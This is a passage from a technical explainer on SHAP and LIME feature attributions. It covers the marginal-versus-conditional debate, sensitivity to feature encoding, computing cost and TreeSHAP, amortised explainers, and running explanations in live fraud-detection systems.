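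### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued about this choice since soon after SHAP appeared. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the dispute its usual name with their paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", and researchers still use both pairs of terms.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP by separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. A change in one real characteristic may go along with changes in others, but an operator can change one number and leave the rest alone, and the program's output depends only on those numbers. If we set the known inputs and let the others vary as they normally do, the average output is exactly the marginal value. The argument does not depend on any theory of how district and ethnicity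 are related in society.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object on practical grounds that conditional SHAP gives scores to features the model never uses. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of each of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional SHAP also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. A firm that deliberately kept a sensitive feature out of its model could wrongly appear to be using it.

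They also found that the simplest way to compute conditional scores fails on continuous data. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or debt, fixing any one of these leaves only her own record. The first feature fixed always gets credit for the whole gap, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. Including near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

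Supporters of conditional SHAP object that the marginal version creates impossible cases. For example, a lender's model might use the size of a loan, its term and the monthly repayment. If marginal SHAP keeps the applicant's £6,000 loan but takes the repayment from somebody else's mortgage, it runs the model on a loan that can't exist. The model had no such examples in training, so its output may be close to arbitrary, but that output still goes into the scores. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional SHAP, the model's output at such points has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that fixed-baseline and marginal methods put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data. LIME has the same weakness when it draws each feature separately.

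Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, make the fullest case for this side. They point out that real features are very rarely independent, and that ignoring this can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. The original definition of SHAP also supports their case, because Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages. In their KernelSHAP software, however, Lundberg and Lee assumed independent features to save work, and so computed marginal averages. Janzing and colleagues think this shortcut was accidentally right. TreeSHAP exists in both versions, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which kind of score a report contains.

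The two experiments don't conflict, but they also don't settle which definition is better, because each team measured error as the distance from the definition it preferred. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley value as the truth. In simulations with a linear model and three features, they found that all their alternatives beat the original KernelSHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues took the truth to be the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, which for a linear model is the marginal score. They tested linear models on smartphone sensor data and found marginal scores more accurate.

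Chen and colleagues tried to resolve this by assigning each version its own use. For the first, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen because the model was linear on the scale they used, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The experiment does show that an applicant relying on conditional scores might waste effort on a feature that the model doesn't use.

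The second task was to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, because it spread credit to genes the model had dropped. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they switched to a type of model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

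A smaller example shows how conditional scores spread credit between correlated features. Suppose a model returns x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, each feature has an average of zero, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. If the features are independent, their scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third have a correlation of ρ and follow a bell-shaped distribution, their conditional scores become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. These are 2.25 and 2.75 at a correlation of 0.5, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation nears 1, while the marginal scores stay at 2 and 3 whatever the correlation.

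Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the application, and that being true to the model suits most uses of explainable AI. But they see conditional scores as useful for checking whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a model to predict death within five years without body mass index. When they added the index to the features to explain, conditional scores gave it credit because it correlates with measurements such as waist size. They acknowledge that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

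Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP relies on impossible combinations of feature values, while conditional SHAP needs a second model of how all the features relate to one another, which can also be wrong. With d features, there are 2^d coalitions to estimate.

Better estimation methods have eased the second problem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) estimates the conditional averages with TabPFN, a model pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. On data about abalone, a shellfish whose measurements are highly correlated, the error was 9.1 when features were assumed independent and about 1.1 with TabPFN. This error measure again favours the conditional approach, because conditional averages minimise it by definition. Explaining predictions for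 162 people with 14 features each still took TabPFN about three days, compared with 35 days for a slightly more accurate method on different hardware.

Olsen and Christensen describe the conditional version as standard, so the disagreement remains unsettled. The marginal version seems better for a loan officer who wants to know what the model did with an application, because it can't attribute any of the result to a feature the model ignores. Its scores are less trustworthy when features are strongly correlated, and many features in credit data are correlated.

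A third approach uses knowledge about causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes scores that account for how changing one feature affects the others, and that separate direct from indirect contributions. In the proxy example, ethnicity gets credit, all of it indirect, if it affects where people can live, but none if some third factor explains both ethnicity and district. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If ethnicity joins first, it gets the full 0.5 and the district gets 0. The score for ethnicity can therefore be 0, 0.25 or 0.5 for the same decision, and choosing among them requires an assumption about society that the model's data may not be able to support.

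### Recoding a feature changes its rank

After a firm has chosen the background data and the version of SHAP, the scores still depend on how it records each feature. For example, it might enter age in years or as "under 50" and "50 and over". It might give each ethnic group its own column or combine the smaller ones.

Suppose that a linear model lowers the risk by half a point for each year of age and that the average age is 40. A 22-year-old gets +9 points for age. If the firm replaces her age with 36, the median of everyone under 50, and the average stays at 40, she gets only +2. Age may then drop out of the short list of reasons.

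Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured such effects on two sets of US census data from Virginia. They trained gradient boosting models to predict whether people earned over $50,000 in the first dataset (46,144 people) and whether they had public health insurance in the second (25,524 people). In one set of tests, the researchers recoded age or race and retrained the model. In the other, they kept the model fixed and recoded only the data used for the explanation.

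For one person in the income data, grouping ages into 12 equal intervals cut the size of the age score from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth, although the model had not changed. In the tests with retraining, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people, which was possible with only eight original features because the study gave every category its own yes-or-no column. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places.

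The tests with retraining are less troubling than those with a fixed model. A model retrained on broad age groups has less information about age, so a lower score for age may describe the new model accurately. With a fixed model, the explanation concerns a slightly different person from the one the model assessed. Hwang and colleagues checked how often the scores still added up to the original decision. When they chose the age boundaries to push age down the ranking in the income data, the scores matched the decision in 88.6% of cases with two age groups and 94.6% with seven. With two groups, about one explanation in nine therefore pointed to the wrong decision.

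Race was easier to hide. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. 98% of the explanations still matched the model's decisions, so checking that the scores add up to the right decision would seldom have exposed the change. This matters when a firm under audit prepares the data itself.

Splitting a feature into columns can also mislead unintentionally. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with separate columns for "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". An explanation may list both as reasons for a low risk of lung cancer, although they record the same fact. The researchers added up the scores of all the columns for race before ranking it. A short list that ranks each column separately could leave race out even when its combined score would put it near the top.

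## The computing cost of an explanation

Because SHAP and LIME rerun the model many times, an explanation can take far longer to compute than the output it explains. In a live system, this computing time can determine which model a firm uses and which version of SHAP it can run.

### Counting the model's runs

Exact SHAP needs a value for every coalition of features. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and 30 features have 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. For each coalition, SHAP runs the model once per background case. With 100 background cases, explaining one prediction over 30 features would take about 107 billion runs. At 10 microseconds per run, that would take about 12 days.

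By default, KernelSHAP samples 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, according to the SHAP library's documentation. For 30 features that is 2,108, or about two in every million possible coalitions. The documentation describes this figure as the number of times KernelSHAP re-evaluates the model, which understates the work because the model must run once per background case for each coalition.

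| Method, with 30 features | Coalitions or copies | Background cases | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP | 1.07 billion | 100 | 107 billion |
| KernelSHAP, default sample | 2,108 | 100 | 210,800 |
| KernelSHAP, one reference case | 2,108 | 1 | 2,108 |
| LIME, default sample | 5,000 | None | 5,000 |

With its default of 5,000 copies, LIME needs 5,000 runs. That is about a fortieth of the runs KernelSHAP needs with 100 background cases, but more than twice as many as KernelSHAP needs with a single reference case. For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests using a single reference value or a small summary of the background data. This saves a lot of time but makes the choice of reference matter more.

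With up to 11 features, KernelSHAP's default sample is large enough to include every coalition. With more features, the scores are estimates. Since version 0.47, the SHAP library has also, by default, kept only the ten features that look most important. If there are 30 features, the other 20 get a score of zero even if the model uses them.

The R package *kernelshap* has different defaults. It calculates exact scores for up to eight features and uses up to 200 background cases, which means up to 51,200 runs for eight features. RAPIDS, a collection of data-science software for graphics processors (GPUs), has its own KernelSHAP with the same default sample as the SHAP library. A GPU can do the runs faster, but it doesn't reduce their number.

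### When exact scores are feasible

For some models, a shortcut gives exact scores without listing the coalitions. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For NP-hard and #P-hard problems, nobody knows a method that fast, and most researchers believe none exists.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that when features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. It is at least as hard because the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average, so anyone who has the scores can work out the average.

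The lender's formula, 10 + 30M + 10D + 20MD, shows how the other direction works. SHAP's weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so we need only the total value of the coalitions of each size. Suppose M is on, and each of the other two features is independently on with probability z/(1 + z). The average score multiplied by (1 + z)² then equals A + Bz + Cz², where A, B and C are the total values of the coalitions with none, one and two of the other features.

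Setting z to 1, 2 and 3 gives 220, 540 and 1,000. The only solution to these three equations is 40, 110 and 70. With M off, the same steps give 10, 30 and 20. The differences are 30, 80 and 50. Multiplying them by SHAP's weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives 40, the same score M had before.

This saves nothing with three features. With 30, it replaces about a billion coalition values with 60 averages for each feature, provided that each average is quick to compute. The averages are quick to compute for linear regression because the average output equals the output for the average inputs. For a decision tree, we can multiply each leaf's value by the chance of reaching it and add up the results. Logistic regression puts a linear total through an S-shaped curve, so the shortcut for linear regression doesn't work, and Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing its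 SHAP scores is #P-hard. Computing them is also #P-hard for neural networks built from such curves.

Logistic regression is a standard credit model, and this result concerns scores for the probability it outputs. Scores for the log-odds, which the model converts into that probability, are easy to compute because the log-odds are linear in the inputs.

Conditional SHAP is much harder to compute without the assumption that features are independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that it is #P-hard even when the probabilities are just the frequencies in a dataset. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to fixed-baseline and marginal SHAP and found that these are often much easier to compute.

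| Model | Fixed-baseline or marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one decision tree, or an ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs | Tractable | Tractable for independent features, hard for a dataset |
| Tree ensemble that outputs only the winning class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

The first two rows can describe the same trees. The trees' outputs add up to a risk score, which SHAP can explain exactly in reasonable time. Explaining the final "approve" or "refuse" decision exactly is hard, which is one practical reason software explains the score and leaves out the cut-off.

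Marzouk and colleagues also list an earlier positive result by Arenas and colleagues (2023) for certain logical circuits with independent features. In these circuits, the inputs to an "and" never share a feature, and at most one input to an "or" is true at a time. Marzouk and colleagues' own positive results allow the background data to follow a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features. Such a model can represent any finite dataset and some dependence between features.

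Hardness results describe the worst case. A particular small network may be easy to explain exactly, and sampling can still give a useful estimate for a large one. Tractable computations can also be slow, as the timings for a random forest below show.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing coalitions

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presented TreeSHAP as a fast, exact method for models made of decision trees. It works because reaching a leaf, the end point that holds a tree's output, depends only on the features tested along the way. Even in a model with 200 features, a path with eight tests involves at most eight of them.

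The marginal version is the easiest to follow. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, credit it with removing the exponential computing time for tree ensembles. It compares the explained case with one background case at a time and checks, for each leaf, which of the two passes each test on the path to it. If a feature's tests rule out both, no mixture of the two cases can reach the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise, let a be the number of features for which only the explained case passes, and b the number for which only the background case passes. Each of the a features gets the leaf's value times (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each of the b features gets minus the leaf's value times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

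The lender's formula can be written as a tree with four leaves. For the applicant with a missed payment and high debt, compared with the reference case that has neither, the calculation is:

| Leaf | Value | Share for the missed payment | Share for the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt | 70 | +35 | +35 |
| Missed payment, low debt | 40 | +20 | −20 |
| No missed payment, high debt | 20 | −10 | +10 |
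| No missed payment, low debt | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | | 40 | 20 |

Visiting each leaf once gives the same scores as before. Home ownership is not on any path, so its score is zero. For an ensemble, TreeSHAP adds up the scores from all the trees.

The other version, called path-dependent, needs no background data. When it reaches a test on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) gives the running time as O(TLD²), where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. This means the time grows in proportion to T × L × D², which doesn't depend on the number of features. For 300 trees of depth 8 with 256 leaves each, the product is about 4.9 million, whether there are 30 features or 300.

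The path-dependent version is exact only for its own definition of an absent feature. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example in which its scores differ from the true conditional scores. They also prove that no change to the algorithm could make it compute the true scores for every tree in polynomial time, unless #P-hard problems are tractable.

According to the SHAP documentation, the marginal version should use 100 to 1,000 background cases, and its running time grows in proportion to their number. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting package, TreeSHAP explains the log-odds by default. A bank that wants scores in percentage points, like those for the refused loan, has to use the marginal version, supply background data and accept the longer running time.

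Later work has made the calculation faster. Linear TreeSHAP, published in 2022, reduces the D² in the running time to D. GPUTreeShap, from the same year, processes the paths through the trees in parallel on a GPU. The SHAP library also offers a fast but rough approximation that considers only one order of the features. According to the documentation, this approximation gives too much weight to the lower splits in a tree and loses the consistency guarantee of Shapley values.

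### Measured times for intrusion detection

TreeSHAP's running time depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed it on three models that use 39 features of network traffic to detect attacks on internet-connected devices. The test set had 5,000 cases, half of them attacks.

| Model | Time to predict 5,000 cases | Time to explain them | Explanation time per case | Explanation time ÷ prediction time |
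|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | 0.0004 s | 5.64 s | 1.1 ms | 13,026 |
| Random forest, 150 trees | 0.025 s | 700.8 s | 140 ms | 28,217 |
| XGBoost, 300 trees | 0.004 s | 1.47 s | 0.29 ms | 358 |

The ratios in the last column are misleading on their own. The decision tree's ratio is 36 times XGBoost's, but its explanations took less than four times as long. The gap is mainly due to the tree's much faster predictions.

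The ratio also depends on how many cases the computer handles at once. For the random forest, it was about 9 for a single case and 28,217 for 5,000. The time per explanation rose only slightly, from 126 milliseconds for a single case to 140 for each of 5,000, but predicting 5,000 cases took less than twice as long as predicting one.

A live system has to meet a deadline in seconds or milliseconds, so the absolute times are more useful. If a payment system allowed 50 milliseconds for an explanation, the random forest would miss the deadline and XGBoost would meet it. The relevant XGBoost time is the 3.3 milliseconds it took for a single case, more than ten times its average in bulk. At the bulk rates, explaining Tolay's full test set of 3.09 million cases would take about 120 hours for the random forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost, which is one reason to explain only selected cases.

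All these timings come from one Windows computer with a ten-core processor, and Tolay timed the explanations of 5,000 cases only once. The random forest's time per case was similar in repeated runs on smaller batches, so the large gap between it and XGBoost is unlikely to be a fluke. Tolay attributes the gap to the structure of the models, and the formula for TreeSHAP's running time supports this, since the forest's trees could be 20 levels deep and XGBoost's only eight. But software probably explains part of the gap. According to the SHAP documentation, some models use fast code inside their own package while others use the SHAP library's code, and even the single decision tree took almost four times as long per case as 300 XGBoost trees.

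LIME needs 5,000 runs for one explanation. Based on the prediction times, those runs would take roughly 25 milliseconds on the random forest, well under TreeSHAP's 140, although LIME would also need time to make the copies and fit its surrogate. On XGBoost, the runs would take about 4 milliseconds, compared with 0.29 for TreeSHAP. Whether TreeSHAP is faster than LIME therefore depends on the tree model. KernelSHAP with 100 background cases would be slower than TreeSHAP on both models, taking about one second on the forest and 170 milliseconds on XGBoost.

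The random forest raised false alarms on 0.23% of harmless traffic, half of XGBoost's 0.46%. A security team might accept its slow explanations in return for fewer false alarms to investigate.

### A one-second deadline at a water plant

TreeSHAP cannot explain a neural network. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) tested KernelSHAP on a network that looks for attacks in data from a small working water-treatment plant. The plant records data from its sensors, valves and pumps every second, so the researchers required each explanation to take no more than one second.

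The network takes 69 features over ten seconds, which makes 690 inputs. The researchers varied KernelSHAP's sample from 500 to 8,000 coalitions and the background data from 10 to 320 cases. Many combinations missed the deadline. KernelSHAP also often needed more than the GPU's 16 GB of memory, and the largest setting couldn't run because it exceeded the computer's main memory as well. That setting creates 2.56 million altered copies of the input, which would fill about 7 GB at four bytes per number, before the network processed any of them.

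The researchers' own method, ShaTS, groups the inputs before scoring them. It treats all the readings from one device as a single player, which leaves 44 players instead of 690. ShaTS met the deadline in most settings, and its computing time barely changed when the researchers lengthened the window from two seconds to 60. KernelSHAP had more inputs to score as the window grew, and it soon missed the deadline.

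Grouping features changes what the scores mean. Suppose a model adds 30 points to its output only when three features are present together. Each feature gets 10 points if scored separately. If we treat two of them as one player, the pair and the third feature get 15 each, because neither can produce the points alone. But a score for the whole device is probably more useful to an operator who needs to know which valve to inspect. Franco de la Peña and colleagues compared ShaTS only with KernelSHAP, so their test doesn't show how it compares with faster methods designed for neural networks.

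### Training a second model to predict the scores

An amortised explainer is a second model that a firm trains to take in a case and output its attribution scores. This spreads the computation used in training over many cases and avoids solving a new regression for each one. FastSHAP, introduced in 2021, is the best-known early example.

The firm doesn't need a stock of finished SHAP scores for this training. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who used amortised explainers to compare their eight versions of SHAP, trained them by minimising:

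the average, over cases x, of the sum over coalitions S of π(S) × [ v(S) − v(empty) − the sum of φ̂ⱼ(x) over j in S ]²

Here φ̂ⱼ(x) is the predicted score of feature j, and π(S) is KernelSHAP's weight for the coalition. In each training step, the software takes a case and some coalitions, runs the original model with the features outside each coalition filled in, and checks how well the predicted scores account for the outputs. It then adjusts the second model to reduce the error. This is KernelSHAP's regression, except that all cases share one set of adjustable settings.

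Once trained, the explainer needs only one pass per case, so it can meet deadlines of a few milliseconds, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out. Training can still take a lot of computation. If it took a billion runs of the original model, an explainer that replaced KernelSHAP at 210,800 runs per case would reduce the total computation only after about 4,700 cases. A large bank could pass that number in minutes, but a small lender that retrains its credit model every month might never reach it, because it would have to retrain the explainer each time too.

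The explainer's scores are predictions, so they contain errors. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared them with KernelSHAP scores from large samples. Of the eight versions, the one that sets absent features to zero had the best agreement. For that version, the explainer found the same top feature in about 90% of cases and, on average, about 90% of the top three. The researchers consider this agreement high, and it was good enough for their comparison. But a different top feature in one case out of ten would be a serious problem for a bank that has to give an applicant the main reason for a refusal.

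Checking that the scores add up will not catch these errors, because the researchers' explainers must produce scores that sum to the difference between the model's output and the reference, even when the individual scores are wrong. Errors are also likely to be larger for cases unlike those in the training data, which may be the cases a fraud analyst most needs explained.

### Explanations from tabular foundation models

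Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, can make predictions for a new table without further training. Explaining them with KernelSHAP takes a lot of computation because each run has to process the table's example rows as well as the case. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces one called ShapPFN, which produces its prediction and a score for each feature together. It adds the scores to a base value to get the prediction (on the log-odds scale). During training, a penalty pushes the scores towards Shapley values.

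On 14 datasets, KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds to explain 50 cases, or about 12 seconds each. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds for all 50. Three slow datasets account for almost nine-tenths of KernelSHAP's total time, and its median time was under two minutes. The researchers report an average speed-up of 1,364 times, using an average that gives extreme datasets less influence. They tested only datasets with few features because KernelSHAP would have taken too long on those with more.

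ShapPFN's scores agreed closely with KernelSHAP's, with an R² of 0.963, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the penalty, R² fell to 0.179, although the scores still added up to the prediction. ShapPFN's predictions were as good on average as those of a similar small model without built-in scores, but worse than TabPFN v2's. The main restriction is that a bank can't attach ShapPFN to its existing credit model and would have to replace that model instead.

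*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) reduced the number of model runs to zero. It uses only a table of cases and the hidden model's outputs for them. Trained on synthetic examples, it predicts the most likely SHAP scores. Its accuracy was comparable to that of explainers given two to ten real SHAP explanations from the hidden model. The raw predictions may not add up to the right total, so a separate step corrects them.

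Fonseca and Stoyanovich suggest that their method could help when outsiders have no access to a model, including in regulatory audits. But they acknowledge that models with identical outputs can have different Shapley values, so the method can't recover the values for any particular model. In the earlier example where district and ethnicity always matched, an auditor would still have to run the model to find out which of the two it used.

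## Running explanations in a live system

To explain its fraud alerts with SHAP or LIME, a bank has to connect the method to a payment system that is already running, and keep records that people can still understand years later. In an invented example, someone uses a customer's card details to buy a £340 phone online at 2 a.m. The bank's model puts the chance of fraud at 62%. The bank blocks any payment above 50%, so it blocks this one, and an analyst reviews the alert in the morning.

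| What the system does | What the bank has to add |
|---|---|
| Turns the payment into features | A saved copy of the exact values the model received |
| Scores the payment and replies to the shop | A record of which version of the model was running |
| Computes the attribution scores | An explainer that can load that version and its background data |
| Turns the scores into written reasons | A table that links features to wording |
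| Shows the reasons to the analyst | A message for cases where the explanation is late or missing |
| Stores the explanation | A record that ties the scores to the payment and the settings |

Explaining a decision later requires a saved copy of the features the model used, which is easy to overlook. For example, the number of payments on a card in the past hour might be four at 2 a.m. but zero if the system looked it up again later that morning. The explainer would then be working from different inputs than the ones the model scored.

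### Before the reply, in a queue or only for some cases

If the bank computes the explanation before it replies to the shop, the reasons are ready at once and come from the version of the model that made the decision. But computing them uses part of the short time allowed for the decision. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* describes one such system at a large payments company. A stalled explainer could hold up the payment, so the software needs a time limit after which it replies without reasons.

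Alternatively, the bank can reply first and put the saved values in a queue for another computer to explain. The shop no longer waits for the explanation, but the queue grows whenever payments arrive faster than the computer can explain them. At the speeds Tolay measured, explaining 100 payments a second would take 15 computers for the random forest, but only a fraction of one for XGBoost. After releasing a new model, the bank also has to keep the old one loaded until the computer has explained every payment the old one scored.

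For banks, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends running TreeSHAP on every payment during the request, with a limit of 50 milliseconds. It recommends counterfactual explanations, which take about 100 milliseconds more, only for payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews. It estimates that such payments make up 2–5% of blocked payments.

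The third option is to explain only selected cases. Tolay compared several rules for choosing them, using intrusion-detection models and a test set in which half the traffic was attacks.

| Cases explained | Computing saved | Missed attacks explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | All |
| Predicted attacks | About 51% | None |
| Cases with an attack probability of 40–60% | More than 99.5% | Few |
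| Predicted attacks and the 40–60% cases | About half | Few |
| Predicted attacks and anything above a low risk threshold | 28–32% | About 90% |
| The same, with a lower threshold | 15–23% | About 95% |

Explaining only predicted attacks leaves out every missed attack, because the model labelled those harmless. Explaining uncertain cases as well adds few of the missed attacks, because the model was usually confident when it missed one. For XGBoost, Tolay had to set the threshold for explanation at an attack probability of 0.65% to cover about 95% of missed attacks. The same problem could affect designs such as the one in *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026), which would explain only highly uncertain cases to save time.

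The savings shrank to 3.3–3.7% at the 90% target and 1.7–2.6% at the 95% target when Tolay used the dataset's natural mix, in which attacks made up about 95% of traffic. The rule explains almost every attack, so it can save computing only on harmless traffic. With XGBoost and the lower threshold, it skipped about 47% of harmless cases in both tests. Those skipped cases are nearly a quarter of all cases when 50% of traffic is harmless, but only about 2.5% when 5% is harmless.

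Nearly all card payments, by contrast, are genuine. If XGBoost's rates held with one fraud per 1,000 payments, the same rule would save about 47% of the computation, while explaining only the alerts would save more than 99%. Explaining the missed frauds too would mean explaining about half of all genuine payments.

It isn't clear that this would be worth doing. When the model misses a fraud, nobody knows at the time, so the explanation is useful only if someone discovers the fraud later. A bank that can rerun old explanations could wait until then to produce it.

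### What a later rerun needs

Besides the payment's saved values, the bank needs the model version, background data, random seed, library version, feature encoding and output scale. It should also keep the model file itself, because a version number is useless if someone deletes the model.

It should also keep the actual rows of background data, since the scores depend on them. The SHAP library sometimes uses only a sample of the rows it receives. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library did not log a message about this until version 0.52.0, released in May 2026.

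A random seed is a number that makes software repeat the same "random" choices. Storing it may not be enough to reproduce an explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the seed for KernelSHAP's sample of coalitions had no effect in their setting. The R package shapr used to set a seed of 1 unless the user chose another, but newer versions set none, so a bank that relied on the default might be unable to reproduce its explanations after upgrading.

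Other upgrades change the scores themselves. Version 0.47.0 of the SHAP library fixed errors in KernelSHAP's log-odds calculations, and version 0.47.1 fixed incorrect scores for missing data in some tree models. Version 0.52.0 corrected how missing values move through XGBoost trees when the library runs on a GPU. Rerunning an explanation in the old version reproduces that version's errors, while the new version may give better scores that don't match the record. An auditor might want both sets of scores, so the bank should keep the whole software environment.

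The record should also include the explainer's name. In *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), two versions of SHAP explained the same neural network's output for 200 observations from fraud data. The correlation between their feature rankings was only 0.49, where 1 means identical order.

Feature encoding often splits one category, such as the type of shop, into several yes-or-no columns, each with its own score. Seldon, which makes software for deploying models, documents an option that adds these scores together. The user has to state where each category's columns start and how many there are. If a retrained model has one more type of shop, the later columns move, and the old settings would add up the wrong ones.

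The scores take up little space. With 30 features at four bytes each, a million payments a day would add about 44 GB a year. But there is no common format for the record, which *Explainable AI in Big Data Fraud Detection* (2025) cites as a limit on the use of explanations in audits.

### Scores that add up on a different scale

The odds of fraud are the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the bank keeps TreeSHAP's default log-odds scale for XGBoost, and its model simply adds up effects on that scale. SHAP compares the £340 payment with a reference payment that has a 1.8% chance of fraud, or log-odds of −4.

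| Feature | Score in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Score in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of £340 | +3.0 | × 20.1 | +39.0 |
| New device | +2.5 | × 12.2 | +32.6 |
| Six-year-old account | −1.0 | × 0.37 | −11.2 |
| Total | +4.5 | × 90 | +60.4 |

The log-odds rise from −4 to 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of fraud. An analyst who sees +2.5 for the new device could easily read it as 2.5 percentage points. Converting +2.5 to a probability on its own gives 92%, which is also meaningless, because the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The new device raises the chance of fraud by 16 percentage points if SHAP adds it first and by 50 percentage points if SHAP adds it last.

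According to SHAP's documentation, the scores do not necessarily add up to the model's probability. For XGBoost, the user has to add the scores to the base value and then convert the total to a probability. Tolay initially checked XGBoost's scores against its probabilities, which was not a valid test. When Tolay repeated the check in log-odds on 50 cases, the largest error was less than 0.000005.

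The scale can also change without anyone choosing it. The SHAP library explains probabilities for scikit-learn random forests. If the bank replaced its forest with XGBoost and kept the same reporting screen, the scores could switch to log-odds but still be labelled "probability". *QuadraSHAP* (2026) offers exact scores on a third scale, the odds themselves, so a "SHAP score" in a record could be on any of the three scales.

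### From scores to reason codes

The system can show the analyst a reason code instead of a score such as +3.0. A reason code is a short label for a standard sentence, such as "amount unusual for this customer". To produce one, the software adds up the scores within each group of related features, discards the groups that lowered the risk, ranks the rest and looks up the wording.

The system has to group related features before ranking them. If the bank used two features for the amount, its value in pounds and its ratio to the customer's usual spending, and they scored +1.6 and +1.4, ranking them separately would put the new device first at +2.5, even though the amount scores +3.0 in total.

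The scores behind reason codes don't have to come from SHAP or LIME. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes how Falcon, the company's fraud-detection product, selects reasons. FICO divides the range of each variable into bins in advance and computes summary statistics of past fraud scores in each bin. When a payment arrives, Falcon finds its bin for every variable and selects the variables whose bins best match the payment's score as the reasons. Each code belongs to one variable or a group of variables, and the analyst sees the codes listed beside the payment. The method suits a live system because most of the calculation is done before the payment arrives. However, a variable can become a reason because similar payments usually score high, even if it had little effect on this payment's score.

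In US lending, the codes also have to match reasons listed in regulation. The online textbook *SHAP in Practice* lists this match, accurate scores and speed as a lender's three main needs from an explainer.

The table of codes needs a single owner. The data scientists know what a feature measures, the fraud team knows which wording helps an analyst, and compliance staff have to approve anything a customer might read. If nobody owns the table, a new feature can go live with no code, and the software may then skip the main reason for a score and show the second most important one. The safest rule is to block the release of any model that has a feature without a code. The table also needs version numbers, because changing the wording for a code changes the explanation even if every score stays the same.

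### Retraining, drift and monitoring

Retraining a model can change the explanations for its decisions without changing its accuracy. Fraudsters often use a new device in a new place, so a model can detect them about equally well from either feature. One version may rely mostly on the device and the next on the location, which changes the main reason given for the same alert. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that tree-based and linear models of similar accuracy give different SHAP scores, even for people they classify identically. It also cites 2022 research in which retraining the same type of model with another random seed changed the SHAP scores.

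The reasons can also change without retraining the model. In the example, each extra pound adds 0.01 to the log-odds, and the reference payment is £40. If customers start spending more and the bank raises the reference to £60, the score for the £340 payment falls from 3.0 to 2.8. The bank should therefore treat new background data as a new release.

An explanation of a model describes later versions of that model less well. Ozechi (2026) tested this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using isolation forests, which flag unusual cases, on fraud data divided into successive periods. Ozechi took the five features that an explanation ranked highest, replaced them with typical values and measured how far the model's output moved. The updated models' outputs moved about a quarter less when the features came from the original model's explanations than when they came from the updated models'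 own. They still moved about 15 times as far as when the features were chosen at random.

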